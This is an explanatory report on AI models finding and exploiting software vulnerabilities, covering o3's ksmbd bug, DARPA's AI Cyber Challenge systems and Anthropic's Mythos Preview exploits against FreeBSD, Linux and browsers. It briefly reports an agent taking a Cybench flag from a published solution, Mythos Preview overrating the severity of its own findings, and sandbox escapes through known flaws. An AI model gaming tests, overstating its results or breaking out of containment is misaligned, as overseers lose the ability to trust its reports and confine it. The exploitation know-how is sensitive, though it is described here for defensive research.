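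The kernel is far too large for one prompt, so he had to choose which code to include. He first selected the code that handles one type of request, session setup, together with the functions it calls, down to three levels. He added the code that receives and sorts requests, to show how the data had arrived. In total, this came to about 3,300 lines. He also told the model which type of bug to look for, explained how ksmbd works and where attacks might come from, and instructed it to report nothing rather than a false alarm. He did not know whether this last instruction helped, and he compared writing his prompt to saying a prayer.

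Heelan gave o3 the same request 100 times. It found the known bug in eight runs and concluded that the code had no bug in 66, and Heelan counted 28 false reports. (These figures add up to 102, so some runs may have produced more than one report.) Given the same request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the bug in three of 100 runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none. Heelan saw a two- to threefold improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, but with counts this small, chance could explain much of the difference.

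By the formula above, an 8% success rate gives a better than even chance of finding the bug in nine runs. Those runs would also produce two or three false reports, which a specialist could easily read. But a real search would also have to cover the rest of the program, and most parts would produce only false reports.

He then gave o3 the code for all the request types at once, about 12,000 lines. Its success rate on the known bug fell to one run in 100. But in the reports from the other runs, Heelan noticed a similar flaw he had not known about, which became CVE-2025-37899. When one connection logs off, ksmbd can release a user's data while another connection is still using it. Heelan believed this was the first public account of a language model finding a flaw that depended on several connections sharing data.

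For this larger selection, Heelan estimated about 50 useless reports for every useful one. The experiment did not include automatic testing of the reports, and o3 did not produce a working proof of concept. Heelan recognised the real flaw because he already knew the program well. He had used the same property of shared sessions to reach an earlier bug.

o3's report on the new bug also made him realise that the fix he had already proposed for the first one was inadequate, because it ignored a second connection. When he went back through o3's earlier reports, he found the same mistake in some of them but not in others.

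### What Heelan supplied

The experiment shows that a model could find a serious kernel flaw without tools, but a person did much of the work that a scaffold would otherwise do. Heelan picked a component where he had already found bugs, named the type of bug, assembled the code and judged the results. In the first test, he also knew where the bug was and included exactly the levels of functions the model needed to understand it.

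He did try to make this selection reproducible by a program. A tool could go through the request types one by one and collect the functions each one calls. The second test needed even less knowledge because he included every request type. The new flaw turned up in this broader selection, so he had not led o3 to its location, although he had told it to look for that type of bug.

o3 could take in all 12,000 lines, but its successes at finding the known bug fell from eight to one, which suggests why the choice of code matters so much. Heelan expected giving a model a whole codebase at once to fail for the same reason, but thought o3 had a reasonable chance on problems that fit into fewer than 10,000 lines. Carlini and colleagues' later system for Mythos Preview let the model choose which code to examine.

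Heelan did not also test o3 with a debugger or a shell, so his results do not show how much such tools would have helped. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), he instead built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and asked them to exploit an unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, with various modern defences in place. The agents produced more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six and Opus 4.5 in four.

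### Puzzles that no longer separate the leading models

Turtayev and colleagues regarded InterCode-CTF as finished and recommended harder collections. Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from four competitions, became one of the standard replacements, but within two years the best systems went from solving under 20% to more than 80% of the 33 puzzles tracked in *CT0* (2026), with three attempts at each. The top two systems solved 28 and 27 puzzles, a difference too small to show which is better.

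In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had solved all 35 Cybench puzzles it attempted, in all ten trials. Anthropic judged that Cybench, like nearly all of the company's CTF-style tests, was no longer informative enough about leading models. It has since highlighted tests based on exploiting real software, such as ExploitGym.

These near-perfect scores depend on generous conditions. The record in *CT0* was set with a limit of $40 per puzzle. When Milner and colleagues ran six strong models on Cybench with a limit of $3 per attempt, a typical model recovered the flag in only 36% of runs. In one of these runs, the agent could not connect to the program it was supposed to attack and took the flag from a published solution. Similar problems may have caused some of the failures.

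Scaffolds still help with puzzles, too. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviews results from several collections and finds that agent scaffolds raise scores substantially in every category compared with a model alone, with the largest gains in web puzzles and the smallest in cryptography that requires new mathematics.

Researchers can still learn something from old puzzles by comparing how models solve them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment with tasks that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all solved. A language model read pairs of correct solutions and judged which had come from the more capable model. Across four subjects, including security, predictions of performance on harder tasks based on these judgements had about a fifth of the error of predictions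 that assumed new models matched the average of earlier ones. For the security puzzles, which came from InterCode-CTF and Cybench, the error rose about fourfold when the researchers hid the commands and their results from the judge.

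## Teams of agents and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

While Palisade was simplifying its agent, other researchers were dividing the work among several agents. A single agent on a long search tended to fill its context window or get stuck on one idea, as in the hacking puzzles. Designers can ease both problems by giving each part of the search to a fresh agent and having another agent decide what to try next.

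Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested this idea on web applications in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), without giving the system descriptions of the flaws. In their earlier paper, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a single GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it could read the official description of each, but only 7% without the descriptions.

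### A planner, a manager and six specialists

In the new system, a planner explores the website and picks promising pages and kinds of attack. A manager then chooses an agent for each job and passes on information from earlier runs. Of the six agents, four specialize in one type of web flaw each, one runs a conventional vulnerability scanner, and one is a generalist. All six have a browser, a command line and five or six documents that the researchers collected from the web.

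The test set consisted of 14 flaws in open-source web software (the first version of the paper counted 15), all published after GPT-4's training data ended. Fang and colleagues call them zero-days because the agents received no description of them, but the flaws were already public, which makes them N-days by the usual definition. The researchers rebuilt each application in a sandbox and read the agents' records to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

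In the first version of the paper, the team of agents exploited 53% of the flaws within five attempts and succeeded in 33% of individual attempts. These rates were 2.7 and 4.5 times those of a single GPT-4 agent. Two conventional scanners exploited none of the flaws. The revised version lowers the team's rates to 42% and 18%.

Fang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what had produced the gain. When they replaced the specialists with a generic agent, success in individual attempts fell to a quarter of the full system's rate. It also fell to a quarter, or about 8%, when they kept the specialists but took away their documents. That is barely above the single agent's 7%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the knowledge the researchers supplied. The division of labour may have helped the agents use that knowledge, since each had to read only about its own type of flaw.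 But the researchers did not test a single agent with all the documents, and the percentages are rough because the test included so few flaws.

One attempt by the team could also include several tries. On one website, the manager sent in the same specialist three times. The first run stopped soon after logging in, the second exploited a flaw that was not in the test set, and the third found the right one. The arrangement could not make up for a weak model. The team exploited nothing when it used Llama 3.1 or Qwen 2.5 instead of GPT-4.

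### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, sponsored much larger systems. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, teams had to build programs that find and patch flaws in real open-source software without human help. According to DARPA (2024), nearly 40 systems at the August 2024 semifinal together found 22 planted flaws in five projects and patched 15. Seven teams went on to the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025.

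*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final. Its writers include organisers and members of three finalist teams, one of which won. The systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They wrote most of them by hand, inspired by old vulnerabilities, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training.

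There were 48 scored tasks. In 16 of them, a flaw could be anywhere in the project. In the other 32, the systems received a recent change to the code and had to find flaws that the change had introduced. Eight tasks contained no planted flaw, but the systems could still find real ones.

Every scored project came with test drivers, small programs that feed generated input to one part of the software. To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made one of these drivers crash, hang or trigger an error detector. This rule gave the contest a reliable way to check reported flaws, but it excluded logic bugs that produce no such signal, like the Graylog flaw described earlier.

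A proof of concept earned up to two points and a patch up to six, because a patch saves developers more work. A system could also earn up to one point for judging whether a static analyser's warning was correct, and up to seven for linking a proof of concept, a patch and a warning that concerned the same flaw. It could lose as many points for a wrong link as it would have gained for a correct one. The points available for proofs of concept, patches and judgements of warnings fell to half by the deadline. A system also lost part of its score for a task if many of its submissions were wrong, but the penalty was small, at about 6% when half were wrong and 13% when 60% were.

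### What the seven systems found

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. DARPA had first counted 70 planted flaws, so older accounts give lower percentages. The share found in the semifinal was 37%, but the tasks and budgets were different, so the increase does not measure progress in the technology alone.

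The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, six in C and 12 in Java projects. Maintainers had found and fixed one of these in parallel. The teams supplied patches for 11, all of them for Java (Carney's award slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real vulnerabilities in ten projects, 12 of them with patches.

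| System (team) | Score | Proofs accepted | Patches accepted | Spent on computing | Spent on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $18,500 | $21,100 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain) | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | $63,200 | $12,200 |
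| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | $38,700 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,100 | $600 |

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, but it counted each proof, patch, judgement and link as a separate task. Carney gives total spending as $359,000, which comes to about $6,600 for each planted flaw found. That figure includes the cost of all the patching and of work duplicated among the seven teams.

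Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between first place and the rest to stability, so the scores reflect the teams' methods less than one might expect. Buttercup stopped gaining ground after the third of seven phases and RoboDuck after the fourth, probably because one project, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered. BugBuster lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Even Atlantis silently failed on every task from one Java project.

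### Inside Atlantis

Team Atlanta's researchers came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes their system. For every task, a manager program compiled the code, set a budget and started separate modules for finding flaws, patching them and assessing static-analysis warnings. Two bug-finding modules worked on each project, one built for its language and one that handled both C and Java.

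Most of Atlantis's components were for fuzzing. On C code, it ran three established fuzzers side by side, because each works better on some programs than on others, and passed useful inputs between them. Static analysis helped direct the fuzzers. In Java projects, for instance, it looked for functions that are dangerous when outside data reaches them, such as those that run system commands, and the fuzzers concentrated on those places.

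The simplest use of language models was to write short programs that generate inputs in the format the target expects, so that the fuzzer didn't waste time on inputs the software would reject immediately. Models also supplied keywords for the fuzzer and suggested ways to alter its inputs.

Team Atlanta's *MLLA* describes the module that relied most on models, a team of five agents. One agent looked up functions for the others, another chose promising entry points, and a third traced how those led to dangerous code. A fourth judged which suspected bugs were likely to be real, and the last wrote programs that generated inputs to trigger them. Atlantis also passed these inputs to the fuzzers, which made many small changes to them and could produce a crash from an input that had narrowly failed to cause one. Team Atlanta credits the five agents with at least seven vulnerabilities, a number it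 worked out from the organisers' records because it had switched off much of its own logging to save money.

The manager program reran every crashing input in a copy of the organisers' environment. If the task concerned a recent change, the manager also checked that the older version of the code did not crash. It then removed duplicates by comparing stack traces, which list the functions that were running at the moment of each crash. The surviving logs show 1,003 proofs of concept from Atlantis's modules, of which 118 passed verification. The organisers accepted 43 as correct and distinct.

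Atlantis sent each distinct proof to a group of eight patching agents with different designs, two of them existing open-source coding agents. When an agent produced a patch, Atlantis rebuilt the program, checked that the input no longer crashed it and ran the project's own tests. A language model also judged whether the patch fixed the underlying cause. Before submitting a patch, Atlantis tested it against every relevant proof it had collected, since a patch can stop one input from crashing the program but miss another with the same cause.

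### RoboDuck, BugBuster and plain fuzzing

Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) noted that the finalists disagreed about whether AI should replace traditional tools or supplement them. Theori's RoboDuck went furthest towards replacing them. It also ran ordinary fuzzers, but it worked mainly from a list of suspected bugs drawn up by language models and a static analyser. A model discarded the unlikely ones, using the probabilities of its own answers as a measure of confidence. For each remaining bug, an agent with access to the code and a debugger first tried to write an input that reached the suspicious line, and then one that triggered the bug. Naptime's agent worked in a similar way, but RoboDuck repeated the process for a whole queue of suspected bugs.

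RoboDuck earned more points for Java proofs than any other system and more points per dollar overall. It spent less than a third as much as Atlantis. But it could submit patches without first proving that the flaw existed, and it submitted bursts of wrong patches on a few tasks. It missed second place by 8.7 points because it lost 16.3 to the accuracy penalty.

BugBuster, by contrast, relied on fuzzing and program analysis, and used models in bug-finding only for supporting jobs such as generating starting inputs. It spent $1,100 on models and had 41 proofs accepted, seven more than RoboDuck and two fewer than Atlantis. In C, it earned nearly as many points for proofs as Atlantis (49.1 against 52.6). In Java, it earned 21.1, while RoboDuck earned 31.6 despite stalling partway through.

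A later experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps explain this pattern. They ran a conventional parallel fuzzer on the planted flaws, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each test driver, and repeated the test three times. Without any language model, the fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C, but only four of the 23 in Java). Java inputs often had to satisfy more elaborate rules, and the fuzzer started with poorer examples for Java. The experiment somewhat favored the fuzzer because it ran only on drivers known to reach a flaw.

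The finalists found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Triggering some of them required a valid file in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form. Others lay behind a check that a fuzzer has almost no chance of passing by random changes, for example one that decodes the input before comparing it with a pattern. A model can read the check in the source code and write an input that satisfies it.

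Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to language models, because nearly every team had added them to its fuzzers and few had made other improvements. Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in tasks that showed the systems a recent code change. Models were thus most useful when they had only a little code to reason about, as in Big Sleep's search of SQLite. Two of the teams had fuzzers designed to target changed code, but these found no flaws of this kind that the other teams had missed.

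### Why pipelines suited these models

The models of 2024 and early 2025 could understand a piece of code and write a suitable input, but they could not reliably do so many times in a row. Two planted flaws in the download tool curl required several encryption or encoding steps in the right order, and every system failed on them. A fuzzer doesn't understand code, but it can try inputs for hours with little computation, and a crash detector reports only real crashes. Pipelines combined these strengths and gave the model only short tasks whose results could be checked. Buttercup's designers avoided the most powerful reasoning models because they believed mid-range ones would be enough if the problem was well divided. Buttercup finished second, which gives that view some support.

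This reason for using pipelines weakens as models improve. Galea Curmi and Wilde found in 2026 that extra information about a program's structure helped weaker models far more than the strongest one. Zhang and colleagues expect better models to allow simpler systems, but they think conventional tools will remain useful because models make errors and are inconsistent. They did not test the finalists' systems with individual parts removed, so nobody knows how much worse Atlantis would have done without its team of five agents, for example.

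Other parts of the pipelines do work that is still needed with a better model. They compile each project, divide the budget and keep the system running when one task fails, and many of the finalists' losses came from failures in this ordinary engineering. A stronger model could do some of this work itself, but Zhang and colleagues found that the teams had hardly tried using agents for it. OpenAI still chose a five-stage pipeline to search the Linux kernel in 2026.

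Duplicate proofs are another lasting problem, and more productive models make it worse. Lacrosse generated more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw. But a filter that is too strict can discard distinct bugs. The networking tool shadowsocks contained five planted overflows in one long function, and several systems mistook them for the same bug because the crashes differed only in their line numbers. Systems that tested each input only once also threw away valid proofs of one flaw, which caused a crash only on the second run of the same input.

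Verification worked much better for proofs than for patches. To see what a simple agent could do, Zhang and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code a working proof for each planted flaw and up to nine chances to write a patch. For 53 of the 63 flaws, it produced a patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, but expert reviewers found that 20 of these patches were wrong. Some only suppressed the symptom, and others changed the program's intended behaviour. In one image library, a patch stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

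That left Claude Code with 33 correct patches, two more than the contest accepted from Atlantis. The comparison favors Claude Code, which did not have to find the flaws or work on dozens of tasks at once. Atlantis and Buttercup had lower patch error rates, at 16% and 21%. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems tested patches against several proofs, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review the result. These extra stages probably helped, though the systems also attempted different sets of flaws.

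### The released systems in 2026

All seven teams published their code, as the rules required. More than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The teams had written their software for the competition's cloud environment, which no longer existed. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Four teams had released a local version or instructions for making one, but researchers could not take a component from any of the systems and combine it with another team's.

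Chin and colleagues, many of them from Team Atlanta, built a common framework called OSS-CRS to solve this. They moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding modules into it, and each took between one and just over four days of work. They left out some auxiliary parts, including a technique that calculates inputs by solving equations derived from the program. That technique had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the final.

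The reduced system ran on a single machine, with up to 24 hours and $50 of language-model use for each project. It found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, including three of high severity. When the paper appeared in March, maintainers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed a fourth, but had not yet replied to the other six reports. The version Chin and colleagues presented in August lists fewer bugs, seven in six projects, with one of high severity. By then, they had moved components from every finalist's system into the framework.

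The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, adopted OSS-CRS in April 2026. The announcement, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026), credits Team Atlanta with using the framework to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP. OSS-CRS can also collect patches from several systems and select the one most likely to be correct. Human review is still necessary, because when the OSS-CRS team examined 630 AI-written patches by hand, between 20% and 40% were wrong despite passing every automatic check. The foundation therefore plans to have people check both reports and patches before they reach maintainers.

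## Claude Mythos Preview: one agent in a container

The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge added fuzzers, task managers and checking programs to their models because they did not trust the models of the time with a long search. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities from a system with almost none of this extra software. The system used Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic withheld from the public but offered to selected organisations for defensive work, under a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Carlini and colleagues explained how they had tested the model.

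### Earlier searches with Opus 4.6

Carlini and colleagues reused a simple scaffold from Anthropic's earlier searches. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its testers put the model in a sandbox with Python, debuggers and fuzzers, and let it decide how to use them. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that, without special instructions, the model found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. According to The Hacker News (2026), the testers focused on memory corruption and checked every flaw to make sure the model had not invented it.

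The team then moved to Firefox, which they considered a harder and more realistic target. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how they first asked Opus 4.6 to rediscover old Firefox flaws. It succeeded surprisingly often, but its training data might have included them, so the team switched to the current version, where any unreported flaw had to be a real discovery. The search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and led to 112 reports. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 resulting vulnerabilities as high severity, almost a fifth as many as it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025.

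### The container and the request

For each run with Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues launch a container, an environment isolated from the internet and other systems. It holds the target program, ready to run, and its source code. They start Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and give it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asks it to find a security vulnerability. The agent decides what to read, what to test and when to stop. In some runs the team also wanted exploits, so that Anthropic could report the most severe bugs first, and they added little more than a sentence to the prompt to ask for them.

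The scaffolding around these runs only ranks the files from 1 to 5, assigns each agent a different file, and has a final agent check the reports. A file ranked 1 might only define constants, while one ranked 5 might process raw data from the internet or check users' identities. Assigning different files keeps the agents from reporting the same bug hundreds of times, and the final check filters out reports of bugs that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.

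For programs without published source code, the model first reconstructs plausible source code from the compiled program. The agents then search the reconstruction for vulnerabilities and check any they suspect against the original program.

### How direct the access was

A single run is close to the bare-shell end of the scale, but the whole process is more like a short pipeline that ranks, searches and checks in a fixed order.

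These stages organise the work but add hardly any security expertise. By contrast, Fang and colleagues gave their agents documents about each type of web flaw, and Team Atlanta built fuzzers and static analysis into Atlantis. In Anthropic's system, the same model does the ranking, searching and checking, relying on what it learned about software in training. Someone with access to the model and Claude Code could probably reproduce the rest with a short script.

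The division by file may still matter a great deal, since o3 did much worse in Heelan's experiment when he gave it more code at once. An agent assigned one file starts with a small amount of code but can still read the rest of the source. Carlini and colleagues did not report a search without the ranking or the division, so we don't know how much these steps contribute. Each run counts as "direct access", and the complete search consists of hundreds of such runs working through a list.

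Later results may owe more to scaffolding. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme's first progress report, reports that in May 2026 Anthropic began sharing tools that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview. One maps a codebase, starts several scanning agents and sorts their findings. Another identifies likely attack targets and sets priorities for the model. The partners' discoveries are therefore weaker evidence for the simple set-up used in April.

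### The same tests with different models

The best evidence for the model's own contribution comes from two tests that Anthropic also ran on older models.

The first test measured only exploitation. The model received crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and made five attempts starting from each category. To succeed, its exploit had to read a secret file and copy it elsewhere, which code on a web page should never be able to do. The browser's sandbox was absent, as in the earlier experiment with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts and gained partial control in another 29, while Opus 4.6 produced two exploits.

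However, almost all of the 181 successful runs relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash they had started from, according to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the document that accompanies a model's release and describes its tests. When the testers repeated the experiment without crashes from those two bugs, Mythos Preview still made at least partial progress in about 85% of attempts but completed an exploit in only 4.4%, according to *Firefox 147*, a web page that reads the figures off the card's charts.

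Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, and Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. The ninetyfold difference in successes therefore mostly reflects how consistently each model could pick the two most promising bugs and exploit them. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when those two bugs were removed. After reading some of its runs, Anthropic suspected that the model had identified the two bugs as promising but could not exploit them, and that it explored the other bugs more thoroughly once they were gone.

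The second test combined finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz, with one run for each of roughly 7,000 entry points (the places where a fuzzer feeds data into a program). It grades the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale, from a basic crash (level 1) to complete control over what the program executes next (level 5).

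Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 in about 100 and level 3 in one. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, two to four times as many as either older model, depending on whether the older models' level 1 counts include their level 2 crashes. It also caused a handful of crashes at levels 3 and 4. Neither older model reached the top level, full control of a fully patched target, and Mythos Preview did so in only ten of 7,000 runs, or one in 700.

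These comparisons show that a better model can make a large difference inside the same simple scaffold. They cannot show how much the scaffold contributes, because Anthropic did not vary it. A fixed scaffold can also suit one model better than another, as with GPT-4o's low score in the original InterCode agent. But Anthropic first developed the Firefox test with Opus 4.6, so the test is unlikely to have favoured Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later found that Mythos Preview also led on a public benchmark where Anthropic ran its models in an identical harness.

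Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these abilities. They attribute the abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

### What the OpenBSD flaw cost

OpenBSD is an operating system that has a reputation for security and runs on many firewalls and routers. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in how OpenBSD handles TCP, the protocol that most internet connections use to deliver data completely and in order. Since 1998, OpenBSD has supported a feature that lets a receiver report which pieces of a transmission have arrived, so the sender needs to resend only the missing ones. The code for this feature checked the end of each reported range but not its beginning.

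This mistake was usually harmless, but Mythos Preview found that it became dangerous in combination with a second mistake, which normally could not take effect. The missing check allowed numbers so far apart that comparing them caused an overflow and gave the wrong answer. The program then reached a state that its developers had good reason to think impossible. An attacker could use the two mistakes together to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered TCP connections, but not to take control of it.

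Carlini and colleagues report that their search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the TCP flaw cost under $50. Google did not give the size of its search with Big Sleep.

The run that found this serious flaw in a well-defended operating system cost $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The cost of finding such a flaw therefore has to include the failed runs. If each run costs c dollars on average and a share p of the runs finds a flaw of this kind, the expected cost of finding one is c/p. With an average of about $20 and one success in 1,000 runs, that comes to about $20,000. A single success is a poor basis for estimating p, so another search of a similar system could cost much less or much more.

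The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings, an average of a few hundred dollars each, but the TCP flaw was the most critical. These amounts appear to leave out the work of the people who validated the reports.

A search of the video library FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. One of the flaws it found is 16 years old and resembles the one Big Sleep discovered in SQLite. FFmpeg used a number to mean "nothing here", but the same number could occur as an ordinary value in a video frame with far more parts than any real video has. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Anthropic says that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical because they expect it would be hard to exploit.

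### Which flaws the model could exploit

Mythos Preview had its clearest success with FreeBSD, another operating system, where it found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server. It wrote an exploit that gives an attacker complete control of the machine over the internet, without logging in. The search covered hundreds of files and took several hours, with no human help after the initial request. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

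The flaw was simple. The server copied part of a message into a space that was too small for it. Carlini and colleagues admit that, from reading the code alone, they might have assumed FreeBSD's usual defences made the flaw harmless. Trying to exploit it showed that those defences did not apply to this code. An exploit can therefore help with triage by showing how serious a flaw is on a real system.

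The Linux kernel was harder to exploit. Mythos Preview found many memory flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence. The model did produce working exploits for attackers who already had an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen examples, it combined two to four vulnerabilities to gain full control.

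The model also failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that isolates virtual machines on a shared computer. The developers had written the monitor in a language that normally prevents memory errors, but such programs still need some unprotected operations to communicate with the hardware, and the flaw was in one of these. It let a malicious virtual machine write into the host computer's memory, which could easily crash the host.

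Carlini and colleagues did not name the program, because the flaw had no patch yet. Anthropic has since disclosed a flaw in Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor, that fits the description and may be the same one. AWS (2026) thanks Anthropic for reporting it and says it affects only users who turn on an optional feature.

Mythos Preview's results against sandboxes were also mixed. In outside tests described in the system card, it was good at escaping through known vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes, but it found no new exploit in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software.

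Carlini and colleagues also report exploits for every major web browser. In several browsers, the model found the necessary flaws and combined them without help. The researchers then worked with it to make the resulting exploits more powerful. One of these let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel when someone visited a malicious web page. Because people helped with the most severe exploits, these are weaker evidence of what the model can do alone than the FreeBSD exploit is.

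Because most of the new flaws were still secret, the team used already disclosed ones (N-days) to demonstrate exploitation publicly. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025, and it selected 40 as potentially exploitable. More than half of its attempts to exploit these succeeded. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In a few cases, the model referred to exploit guides published by other people, so some of the successes may have come from memory.

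In June, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) examined this ability again in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. According to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*, Mythos Preview developed exploits for 18 of 21 known Microsoft flaws, the first within 31 minutes. Microsoft had considered exploitation unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21.

### Memory errors and flaws without an oracle

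Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail are memory errors. They chose this type partly because critical software is largely written in C and C++, and because developers have audited that software so often that finding the remaining bugs is a demanding test. Memory errors were also practical to study, since AddressSanitizer can confirm them automatically and Anthropic's researchers had the experience to judge them. The researchers had not come across any false positives in FFmpeg.

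The model lacks this help when it looks for logic bugs, so the evidence for them can be thin. For example, Mythos Preview reported that wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections, reused a value that should be different for every message it encrypts. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) says that the model found the flaw by static analysis, that nobody had yet reproduced it on a running program, and that the report includes no input to trigger it. Claude and an outside security firm rated the flaw as high severity, while the maintainers rated it as medium.

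But some of the model's most serious findings were also bugs that a crash detector would miss. In another part of wolfSSL, the model found a flaw that let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. Anthropic says the model also built an exploit that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. wolfSSL was already testing its roughly two million lines of code with its own AI tools.

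### Hashes in place of details

When Carlini and colleagues published their results, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Publishing details of the unpatched ones would have helped attackers, so outsiders had to take the claim of thousands of serious flaws largely on trust.

The team published hashes of some of the secret reports and exploits to make itself accountable. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. In practice, nobody can work out the file from its hash or create a different file with the same hash. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can calculate its hash and confirm that the company already had that exact report when it published the hash. Anthropic promised to release each document no later than 135 days after informing the affected developers.

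Until the document is published, a hash proves very little. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. Even after publication, the hash confirms only that the document existed at the time. Other people still have to test whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, and the hash doesn't show how much human help the model had.

Anthropic later built a larger public ledger. According to Anthropic's dashboard (2026), it contained 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026, covering findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hash covers the project's name, a description of the flaw, the severity ratings and the steps to reproduce it, where known. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the hash stays on the ledger with a note, so the company cannot quietly remove its mistakes. The dates beside the hashes are less reliable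 evidence, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared.

In June, the security company VulnCheck criticised an early version of the ledger. That version omitted the FreeBSD flaw, the best-known result from April, and listed only 27 fixed vulnerabilities, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 published security advisories. The November version includes the FreeBSD flaw and names flaws in widely used programs such as the Linux kernel, the encryption library OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL. Outsiders can now examine far more of the evidence than they could in April, but still only a small part of the total.

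### How well the model judged severity

Carlini and colleagues' estimate of thousands of serious flaws depended on the model's own severity ratings. To check these ratings, professional contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand. They gave the same rating as Mythos Preview in 89% of the reports and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if the same held for the remaining findings, those findings would include over a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones.

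A larger check in May was less favourable. By then, reviewers, most of them from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated as high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real vulnerabilities but only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of nearly 500 real flaws.

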